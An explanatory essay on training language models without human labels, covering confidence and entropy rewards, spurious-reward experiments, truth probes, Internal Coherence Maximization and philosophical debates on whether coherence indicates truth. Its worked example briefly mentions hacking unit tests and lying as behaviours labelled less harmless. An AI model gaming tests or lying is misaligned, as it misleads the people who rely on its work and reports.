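Voting requires final answers that a program can extract and compare, and a program can't easily do this with long pieces of code. Measuring a model's confidence doesn't require comparing solutions. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded what they call self-certainty, the average distance between these probabilities and a uniform distribution. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a solution of n tokens, the reward is

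r = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% would score 0, 90% and 10% would score 0.51, and 99% and 1% would score 1.61. GRPO uses the scores only to compare solutions to the same problem.

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, used two entropy rewards. One is the negative sum of the entropies at each position:

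r = −Σᵢ H(pᵢ).

The other is the log probability of the whole solution, r = log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model would write solution y. The first favours solutions in which the model had few plausible alternatives at each step. The second favours solutions the model is likely to write, even if it had several plausible continuations along the way.

The table compares MATH-500 scores after training with these rewards and after ordinary training on correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues' results are for the first entropy reward.

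| Study | Model | Before | Trained on its own confidence | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | 30.2 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 43.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.8 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
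| Agarwal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 41.0 | 52.0 |

On most of these models, training on confidence worked nearly as well as training on correct answers. It also seems to have taught skills that carried over to other tasks. After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on its confidence in mathematics alone, its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%. Training on correct answers left it at 8.5%.

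*Right Question Is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang et al., 2025) combines the vote with entropy. The method groups solutions by meaning, treats each meaning's share of the solutions as its probability, and trains the model to lower the entropy of those shares. If five of eight solutions end in 12 and three end in 15, the entropy is 0.66. If all eight agree, it is zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of mathematics tests rose from 33.7% to 51.6%.

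Training on confidence made little difference on a task about values. Agarwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B predict whether a person would agree with a new statement, given that person's earlier statements. Its accuracy was 65.9% before training and at most 66.3% afterwards. They conclude that the method works only where confidence correlates with correctness, and that it is less suited to aligning a model with human values. Tasks involving human values are among those for which people most want a substitute for labels.

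### Weak starting points

Many of the largest gains come from models that were performing well below their ability. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which also rewards low entropy, reports this for the Qwen2.5-Math models. They began at or near zero in its tests because they often failed to follow instructions, so their gains looked very large. Models that already followed instructions improved too.

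Zuo and colleagues' results by difficulty support the same conclusion. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved a smaller share of the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than of the medium ones (36.3%), so much of its trouble had little to do with mathematics. Training raised its score by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 points on the hardest, and cut the length of its responses to the easiest by 73%. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, given a chat-style prompt, wrote repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. Their method raised the score to 71.1%, which is hard to explain unless the model could already do most of the arithmetic.

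A better prompt can produce part of the same gain without training. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt of meaningless filler text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. A fair test of a training method should therefore compare the trained model with the untrained model using its best prompt. Otherwise, the measured gain includes any improvement that a better prompt alone would have produced.

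The weak start also complicates the comparison with the initial majority vote. If the initial model rambles or fails to state an answer, its majority vote is less accurate too, so the trained model can beat that vote without learning any new mathematics.

### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the reward needed to carry any information about correctness. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards, keeping everything else the same. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

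| Reward | A solution earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | it matches the answer key | +29.1 points |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | +27.1 |
| Wrong answers | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a simulated coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it puts an answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

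On this model, rewarding answers by majority vote was only 5.7 points better than rewarding them by coin toss. Rewards that were wrong by design did nearly as well, so the full results give little support to the conclusion that votes are an excellent substitute for labels. An experiment that compared only majority votes with correct answers would have led to that conclusion.

Shao and colleagues trace the gains from random rewards to clipping, a part of the GRPO algorithm that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Clipping keeps the updates from random rewards from cancelling out, and the remainder strengthens habits the model already has. They argue that the gains don't arise because most of the rewarded solutions are correct. GRPO compares solutions within a group, so if most of the rewarded solutions are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, and the advantages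 average out to zero. When they removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, although single runs sometimes rose or fell by chance.

One of those habits is called code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program in 65% of its solutions and predicted the program's output, because it could not run it. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 90% or more. Across the rewards, problems on which the model switched from plain language to code accounted for an average of 58% of the total gain. Rewarding any solution that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

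The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern. It wrote code in 92% of its solutions, but only 39.9% of those were correct, compared with 61.5% of its plain-language solutions. Most of its gain came from switching from code to plain language, even when training rewarded wrong answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so rewarding them still reinforces largely correct reasoning.

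Majority votes or confidence may still carry information, but a gain on Qwen2.5-Math cannot show that they do, because that model improves with almost any reward. Outside the Qwen family, random and wrong rewards almost never helped. OLMo-2-7B improved substantially only with correct answers.

Entropy has a similar problem, since raising it can improve the same family of models. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* examines an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 rose by 27.4% when researchers trained it only to increase its entropy. If a model improves whether training makes it more or less certain, the improvement is weak evidence that its more certain answers are more likely to be correct.

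### Tests on other models, and replies

Shao and colleagues repeated the test-time method on ten models. It worked on the Qwen models, but few of the others improved. Zuo and colleagues responded to the criticism by testing more model families. MATH-500 scores rose by 5 to 18 points on all four Llama and Mistral models they added. The MATH-500 score also rose for DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already had extensive training in reasoning. Its AIME score went from 51.7% to 69.2%, although on a test of 30 questions this is only about five more correct answers.

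The two groups' findings on Llama models conflict, and the training settings may be responsible. Zuo and colleagues report that an unsuitable temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words) or batch size could by itself make their method fail. If the settings are responsible, a developer without labels would have trouble choosing good ones, because that normally requires checking the results against correct answers.

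Zhao and colleagues answered with a control experiment on Qwen2.5-3B. Random rewards severely damaged performance, while self-certainty improved it, so their gain on this model did not come from the algorithm alone. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their method's results depend on the model. They suggest that its gains on Llama-3.1-8B were small because that model was weaker at mathematical reasoning to begin with. They recommend using entropy minimization as a baseline, to separate what a new training method adds from what the model could already do. Shao and colleagues similarly recommend random and format rewards as baselines.

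The models may also have already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards cause Qwen models to recall memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, which was written after the model's training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

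Contamination cannot explain every gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training datasets that are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, though the model may still have seen the test questions. Zhao and colleagues' gain on OLMo-2 is better evidence, because that model's training data is public and searchable. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* went further and pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. About ten training steps on a single unlabelled example still improved the model's mathematics, logic and programming. That little training can hardly have taught it these skills, so the gain most likely came from abilities it had acquired in pretraining.

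## Eliciting knowledge from a model with mutually coherent labels

Pretraining may give a base model concepts as well as skills. Representing whether one line of a worked solution is right helps a model predict the next, so it may have a concept of correctness that nobody explicitly taught it. The third view, that coherence can replace human labels, depends on the model having such concepts. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that base models, given enough attempts, solve about as many problems as versions trained further.

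On this view, a label mostly indicates which of the model's concepts to apply. If the most coherent set of labels follows the right concept, searching for that set could find the concept without copying human labellers' errors.

### Reading truth from a model's activations

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, looks for truth in a network's activations. It turns a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and records the activations each produces. One statement is true and the other false, but they also differ more obviously in that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this second difference, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from the activation of each one, and does the same for the "No" statements.

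A linear probe then converts the activations into a probability that the statement is true. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes only the probe, not the language model. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ its output for the "No" statement, training minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

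consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when at least one of them is 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the confidence loss, a probe could get zero loss by assigning every statement a probability of 50%, and without the consistency loss it could do so by assigning every statement a probability of 0. Subtracting the averages matters too, because a probe that only detected the word "Yes" would otherwise output 1 and 0 for every pair and have zero loss.

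The losses do not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because replacing every probability p with 1 − p leaves the total unchanged for any consistent pair. Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also describe a way to identify the ends without labels. Joining a statement from each end with "and" produces a false statement, so the end where the probe places it should mean "false".

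On ten datasets with equal numbers of each answer, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' answers and that probe. CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt than the models' answers did. When trained only on Amazon reviews, it averaged 71.8% across the datasets, which suggests that it had found something more general than a property of reviews.

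In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions, hoping that the models would imitate the errors. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations therefore contained information that the model's answers no longer showed. However, the models behaved similarly when the opening questions had correct answers, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the format was unfamiliar, not because it imitated the errors. Burns and colleagues did not test actively deceptive models, and they note that CCS requires the model to evaluate whether its input is true, which it may not always do.

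### Labels that predict one another

Many features of a text come in opposites, so a probe can satisfy the rule about "Yes" and "No" without finding truth. Wen and colleagues responded to this objection with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which requires the labels on different examples to support one another. ICM uses the model's output probabilities, not its activations.

Let D be a set of examples x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N. The mutual predictability of the labels is

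P(D) = Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples and their labels).

To calculate one term, the researchers show the base model every other example with its label, followed by example i, and read off the probability that the model gives to label yᵢ. The second part of the score counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ),

where c is 1 if the two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. Two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right, for example, and response A cannot be both better and worse than response B. The overall score is

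U(D) = α P(D) − I(D),

where α sets the weight of mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50.

They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means getting a program to pass its tests by cheating. Four true-or-false labels allow 16 combinations, but statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, as must 3 and 4, which leaves four. The choice among these four depends on mutual predictability. A model that understands harmlessness should easily predict that statement 4 is true after seeing that statement 2 is true. The next table shows the arithmetic with invented probabilities, assuming for simplicity that all four labels in a row are equally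 predictable.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row has the highest score of the three consistent rows. The second row also labels the statements coherently, but its labels fit the word "harmful" better than "harmless". Unlike CCS, ICM can distinguish a set of labels from its opposite, because the base model has learned what "harmless" and "true" mean.

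The labelling in the last row scores highest. After three examples marked true, a fourth "true" is easy to predict, and with α at 50 the two contradictions, each counted in both orders, lower the score by only 4 points. The penalty is too weak to rule out such labellings, so ICM also repairs contradictions directly during its search.

Mutual predictability differs from the joint probability of a set of answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* defines coherence as joint probability, which it computes by predicting each answer from the earlier ones only. In its example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use mayonnaise and are split evenly among four combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, at 17.5% each. Mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination. But someone guessing a stranger's habits would get an average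 of 0.6 of the two answers right by guessing mayonnaise for both, and 0.7 by guessing mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. So the most coherent set of answers doesn't always contain the answers that are individually most likely to be right.

ICM's score favours mayonnaise even more strongly, because each answer makes the other certain. This would be true even if only 1% of people used mayonnaise, although the joint probability would then be very low. A labelling can therefore score well on mutual predictability even if it is improbable as a whole.

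### The search

With 2,560 examples there are 2²⁵⁶⁰ ways to assign two labels, so nobody can try them all. ICM instead uses a search modelled on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse result early on so as not to get stuck. The search works as follows:

1. Choose eight examples at random, label them at random, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, usually an unlabelled one with a logical link to an example that already has a label. The search can also return to an example it has already labelled.
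3. Give it the label that the base model considers most probable, given all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the highest score.
5. Calculate the change in the overall score, Δ. If the score has risen, accept the new labels. If it has not, accept them with probability e^(Δ/T), where T is a temperature that starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.
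6. Return to step 2.

A correct new label may contradict several wrong ones. If the search repairs contradictions before scoring, it can correct the old labels instead of rejecting the new one.

Each new label adds a zero or negative term to P(D). When α is 50, a label that the model predicts with 90% confidence lowers the score by about 5.3 points, unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. By the published formula for T, the search would accept such a drop about 59% of the time at the start and about 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. Late in the search, it will usually accept a new label only if that label makes the existing ones easier to predict. Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered α to 20 or 30 because the search was rejecting too many labels.

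Starting with random labels for every example often left the search stuck in a poor solution, and starting with no labels gave the model too little idea of the task. Starting with eight labels that were all wrong lowered the final accuracy only moderately, because the search later corrected them.

### Results against correct and human labels

Wen and colleagues then used the finished labels either as examples in a prompt or to fine-tune the base model. The base model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter one for the other tasks. The table shows the percentage of test examples answered correctly. The GPT-4o column is for training on labels from that commercial assistant, chosen by a vote among ten samples.

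| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution right? | 78.1 | – | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0 | – | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | – | 79.7 | 77.0 | – |

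Without any examples, the base models scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, so the labels made a large difference. The human labels for Alpaca came from one person per example, while the test answers came from a vote of four. ICM beat these single-person labels, but that does not show it would beat more careful human labelling.

Wen and colleagues included the blog posts as a task on which models are much better than people. Five hired native speakers were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, and prompting the model with labels from such people elicited less of its ability than ICM did. This is the most direct evidence for the third view, since relying on the labellers would have held the model back. However, five freelancers are not the best people at the task, and there was little left to elicit, since Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that the same base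 model already scored about 75% without any examples, 10 points more than Wen and colleagues had reported.

Labels as accurate as ICM's, but with randomly placed errors, worked substantially worse. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding. The result shows that a model learns more from labels whose mistakes form a pattern it recognises than from labels whose mistakes are random. The patterned mistakes could still be harmful, since the model may learn the pattern too.

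### An assistant trained without human labels

The largest experiment used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues used a version of ICM to label which reply was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. They fine-tuned a reward model on those labels, then trained an assistant against it with reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant the same way, except that its reward model learned from production-quality human labels.

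A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus then scored both assistants' replies to a standard set of prompts. The assistant trained without human labels matched the other on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that human labels are especially good on tasks with clear right answers. Because the scores come from a reward model, they may not reflect whether the replies were correct.

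The ICM reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. The difference was largest on hard chat comparisons and a set of mathematics problems, where the human-supervised model was right 66% of the time and most of the others were near chance. The ICM model did 6% better than a model trained on only 512 human labels. Wen and colleagues argue that this is the relevant comparison for tasks where good human labels are too expensive to collect.

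People still contributed to the unsupervised assistant by writing the task description and the logical rules. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary of the work, that the method gives limited control over the resulting model's behavior, so such input is still needed.

This experiment also used a different version of ICM from the search described above, because production examples can be thousands of tokens long and a prompt cannot hold enough of them. Wen and colleagues split the examples into groups, fine-tuned a model on all the groups but one, and had it relabel the remaining group. Where labels in a group contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was most confident in and changed the others to agree with it. They then repeated the process with the new labels. This version never calculates the overall score and has no step for accepting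 or rejecting a label.

### How much of the method is necessary

Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether an even simpler procedure would do as well. Their method, bootstrapping with enforced consistency, first has the base model label some examples without help. For each maths problem, the method marks the model's highest-rated solution true, along with any other that reaches the same answer, and marks the rest false. If the model considers every solution more likely false than true, the method marks them all false. Eight of these examples go into a prompt for labelling new ones, and 128 of the newly labelled examples go into the final prompt.

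The next table shows how much of the gap each method closed between the model without help and the same model with correct labels. The ranges cover GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels can help because the examples still show the model the task and the form of the answer. On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labelled example came within one percentage point of the accuracy reached with correct labels. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels and reached about 68% with correct ones. Matching the accuracy of correct labels on Alpaca is therefore a very easy test for a method.

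Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a stray space, which probably lowered their scores. Llama models usually attach a space to the start of the next word, so after "The capital of France is " with a space at the end, the model tends to continue with a number, such as "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space improved the results, particularly with random labels. Shrivastava and colleagues used the corrected prompts for their own methods but had to take ICM's scores from the original paper, so their comparison may understate ICM's performance.

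They could not rerun ICM reliably. They used the published code, with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, but the accuracy of ICM's Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would have given a better result, but a developer without correct labels would not know where the peak was. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

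ICM also takes a lot of compute. Each time the search tries a label, it recalculates the predictability of every label already assigned. Labelling n examples therefore takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, or about 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. On four high-end processors, labelling 256 examples took hours, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

The TruthfulQA result has a more specific problem. Wen and colleagues describe their rule for this dataset as saying that two different answers cannot both be true, but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule used the answer key. It required answers with the same correct label to get the same predicted label, and answers with different correct labels to get different ones. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its country's government, and its answers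 include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are false, so the rule forces them to share a label, and a model that knows Rome is a capital can label the other three correctly without knowing anything about them. Wen and colleagues got only moderately worse results on this dataset without the logical rules, so the leak probably does not explain most of ICM's score, but 90.9% is likely too high.

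GSM8K and Alpaca each have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000, the models trained on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points. The unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Their explanation is that a model can learn something new from a large set of correct labels, while its own labels can only bring out what it already knows. Wen and colleagues had expected the opposite, because unlabelled data is practically unlimited. Nobody had tested ICM itself at this size when Shrivastava and colleagues reported their results.

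These findings weaken the case for ICM's search more than the case for eliciting knowledge without labels. On these tasks, a procedure that took little compute was enough to get base models to label a few thousand examples well enough to train on. Coherence still seems to be part of why this worked. Bootstrapping chooses each new label in light of earlier ones, which tends to raise mutual predictability without measuring it, and enforcing consistency was one of the two most useful ingredients. But the datasets were the easy kind that Canavan and colleagues criticise. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their methods to elicit superhuman knowledge, since in real applications some salient and consistent human beliefs are wrong.

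### Moral judgments and the opinions of groups

ICM cannot find a preference that the model has no reason to consider. When Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested whether a base model's moral concepts are prominent enough for ICM to find them, using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

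On 2,024 everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. Chat versions of the same models matched them less often, and fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

Results on a second benchmark varied with the kind of moral reasoning. On common-sense morality, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for the smallest Llama model and from 67% to 96% for the Mistral model. On utilitarian questions, where the model picks the more pleasant of two situations, accuracy for the same two models rose only from 52% and 49% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Another possible reason is that the two situations can differ very little. In one published example, someone plays hide and seek with a younger brother, who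 either giggles or gets tired enough to nap.

A third test combined 38 human rights with 213 identities to produce 8,094 statements, such as that women have the right to equal pay. A model failed if it did not affirm the right. Base models failed in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9% and ICM in 4.1%. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret ICM's lower rate as a reduction in social bias. But every statement has the same correct label, so a method that marked everything true would never fail, and mutual predictability can favour such uniform labelling. The failure rate alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from a tendency to mark statements true.

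In all three tests, "correct" means agreeing with the people who wrote or labelled the benchmark. The labellers for the second were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) showed that ICM can also draw out the views of other groups. The prompt named a group, and ICM labelled survey answers as that group would. A chat model given these labels as examples then predicted the group's answers to other questions. For 13 countries, it was right 71.7% of the time with ICM's labels and 71.2% with real survey answers. For Democrats, Republicans and independents, it was right 81.9% and 81.0% of the time. With labels that were equally accurate but less coherent, its accuracy was about eight points lower on both surveys.

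ICM did not significantly improve the predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and it made those for Brazil worse. On three of the study's four datasets, a small model, OLMo-3-7B, also did worse with ICM's labels than without any examples. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data represents some populations poorly.

For each of the three countries with the worst results, the researchers supplied real survey answers to the four questions where ICM was least sure of its label. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random. Such a large change from four answers suggests that the search could have settled on very different sets of labels for the same country. It also shows that a little outside information can help a lot when the model knows little.

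## Whether coherence is evidence of truth

A set of labels can be coherent and still wrong, so anyone who trusts labels because they are coherent needs a reason to think that coherent labels are more likely to be true. Philosophers in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, were looking for such a reason long before language models existed.

### Coherentism and the coherent novel

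Suppose Lucy believes she will pass tomorrow's exam. She needs a reason, such as that she has prepared well, then a reason for believing that, and so on. Foundationalists hold that the chain ends in beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, such as those that come directly from experience. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified because it fits with the person's other beliefs.

Laurence BonJour defended coherentism in his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. In his account, a belief is justified because it belongs to a justified system of beliefs. A system is more coherent if its beliefs are consistent, support one another in many ways, do not fall into unrelated groups, and leave few oddities unexplained.

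Epistemic coherentism is a theory of what justifies a belief, not of what makes it true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, modern coherentists typically either accept that beliefs are true when they match the world or take the notion of truth for granted. They therefore have to explain why coherent beliefs would be likely to match the world.

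An old objection is that fiction can be coherent too. Olsson (2002) remarks in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a well-written novel may be far more coherent than reality. For any coherent system of beliefs, there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it.

BonJour replied that a justified system must make room for observation by including laws that treat a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs as reliable. These are beliefs that simply come to us, such as the belief that there is a tree outside when we look up. Unlike a novelist, who decides what happens in the story, a person who trusts her observations has to account for whatever she sees. BonJour argued that if her beliefs still stay coherent for a long time, they are probably true.

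Susan Haack's *Coherentism Discomposed* argues that this requirement is ambiguous. If the system only has to include the belief that it takes in observations, a novel could include that belief too. If it must actually take them in, justification depends on experience and not on coherence alone. BonJour later gave up coherentism, and in 1999 he called it "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless" (quoted in *Coherentism*).

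### Lewis's witnesses

C. I. Lewis had made a more modest claim in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). He imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report proves little, but together they can make the story very probable, because a witness who was wrong could have told many other stories. Lewis compared this to drawing the only white marble from a large lot several times in a row. He thought memories support one another in the same way.

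We can check the claim with a small model. Exactly one of ten suspects committed a robbery, and each is equally likely to have done it. A witness names the robber 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If a witness names John, there are two possibilities:

- John did it and the witness is right, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.
- John is innocent and the witness picked him by mistake, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7/9 = 0.07.

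The chance that John did it is therefore 0.03/(0.03 + 0.07), or 30%, up from 10%. If a second witness independently names John too, the two probabilities become 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009 and 0.9 × (0.7/9)² ≈ 0.0054, and the chance that John did it rises to about 62%. A third such witness would raise it to 86%, even though each witness alone is usually wrong.

The result depends heavily on how the witnesses work, as the table shows.

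| The two witnesses | Chance that John did it if both name him |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 30% of the time | 62% |
| Same, but the second copies the first one time in ten | 48% |
| Same, but the second copies the first half the time | 34% |
| Same, but the second always copies the first | 30% |
| Independent, each right 10% of the time | 10% |
| Independent, each right 5% of the time | 2% |
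| Each right 30% of the time, but all mistaken witnesses name the same innocent suspect | 16% |

If there are ten suspects, a witness who is right 10% of the time does no better than chance, so agreement between two such witnesses is no evidence that the suspect they name is guilty. If the witnesses do worse than chance, their agreement is evidence that the suspect is innocent.

In the last row, the witnesses never speak to each other, but one innocent suspect looks like the robber, and every mistaken witness names him. Both witnesses name the real robber 9% of the time and the lookalike 49% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 16% of the time (9/58), so two agreeing witnesses are worse evidence than one.

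Witnesses are also not independent if they draw on the same fact. Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* describes a murder case in which three sources report that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. Together the reports seem to be strong evidence against the butler, but if all three sources saw only the jacket, and two of them guessed the rest from it, the three reports are no stronger evidence than one.

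### Whether coherence can create credibility

Lewis thought each witness needs some credibility to begin with. BonJour replied that Lewis's own example showed that they need none, since independent witnesses who agree closely enough must eventually be telling the truth, whatever their initial credibility.

Let A be the claim that John did it, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two reports that he did. The usual definition of independence is that once we know whether A is true, one report tells us nothing more about the other:

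P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A).

Bayes' rule then gives

odds of A after both reports = odds of A before × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | not A)].

In the model, each ratio is 0.3/0.078, or about 3.86. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by two such ratios gives odds of about 1.65 to 1, which is the 62% above. A report that on its own leaves the probability of A unchanged has a ratio of 1, so any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. Michael Huemer published an argument of this kind in 1997. Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different things, for example one who says that Robert owns a gun and another who says that he is a professional criminal.

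This settles the matter in Lewis's favour only under that definition of independence. Lewis required independence only for the case in which A is false. Suppose John has a 10% chance of being guilty. If he is guilty, both witnesses name him 10% of the time and otherwise neither does. If he is innocent, each names him 10% of the time, independently. One report leaves the probability of his guilt at 10%, but two raise it to 53%, because the witnesses are more likely to name him together if he is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, ironically, Lewis's weaker definition is compatible with BonJour's view.

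Huemer later changed his mind and proposed other definitions, under which individually worthless reports can together provide evidence. William Roche offers a different defence, arguing that by a witness without credibility BonJour meant one whose report leaves the claim 50% likely. With ten suspects, however, such a witness would raise the probability that John is guilty from 10% to 50%, and most philosophers would call that witness credible.

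### When more coherence means less probability

Even if coherence can strengthen belief, it might not do so reliably. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that a more coherent set of beliefs is often less likely to be true. Their example was a detective story in which a murder suspect with an alibi turns out to have an identical twin. A shorter example makes the same point. One source says that Tweety is a bird, and another says that Tweety cannot fly. These statements fit together badly, because most birds fly. If a third source says that Tweety is a penguin, the set becomes more coherent, because the new statement explains the other two, but the three statements are less likely to all be true than the first two alone.

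The three statements together are more coherent than the first two alone, but they are no more likely to all be true, because the third could also be false. Klein and Warfield concluded that coherence does not lead to truth.

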